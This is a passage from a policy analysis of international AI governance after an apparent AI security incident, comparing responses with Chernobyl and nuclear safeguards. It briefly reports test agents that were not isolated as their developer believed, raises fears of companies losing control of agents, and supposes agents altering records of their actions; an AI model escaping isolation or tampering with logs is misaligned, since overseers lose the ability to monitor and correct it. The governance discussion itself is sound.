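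The companies had good reasons for secrecy. Security researchers normally tell the people who can repair a flaw before they tell the public, because publication also helps attackers. Sending the details to all 193 UN members would probably have been reckless. But a common channel could tell each government which systems to replace and by when, and share the mathematics with only a few specialists. The questions that the American and Chinese governments left open in September include whether such a discovery counts as an incident under their arrangement.

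The response to Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent. In April 1986 Swedish technicians detected radiation from the accident before the Soviet Union had announced it. By the end of September governments had adopted a convention obliging states to notify others of such accidents, and it took effect a month later. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA already existed to host the negotiations and pass on the warnings. The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage, so the weaker response to it is not surprising. But the comparison supports founding a small body before a serious accident, even if nobody is ready to give it inspectors.

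### Effect on the three conditions

The largest change was that investigators now had a real attack to study. Before July, fears that a company might lose control of its agents had rested mostly on tests and arguments. The briefers' requests show that countries still lacked a shared definition of an incident and comparable ways to test a model, and that nobody had agreed on how much risk was too much.

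The United States and China agreed to an incident channel. Agreement on a global regulator seemed less likely than in 2023, because the United States had repeatedly rejected one and Russia wanted each state to set its own controls. The September call for an institution did not change that, since neither the United States nor China signed it.

Verification advanced least. The break-in showed that an AI developer may not know what its own systems are doing, a problem inspectors had not faced with plutonium. Nuclear safeguards start with a declaration by the operator, who is supposed to know what the plant is doing. Before July, OpenAI could have declared in good faith that its test agents were isolated from one another, and the declaration would have been false. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to look for activity the developer had missed as well as activity it was trying to hide. Delangue's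 proposal to share complete records of agents' actions would help, provided the agents could not alter the records.
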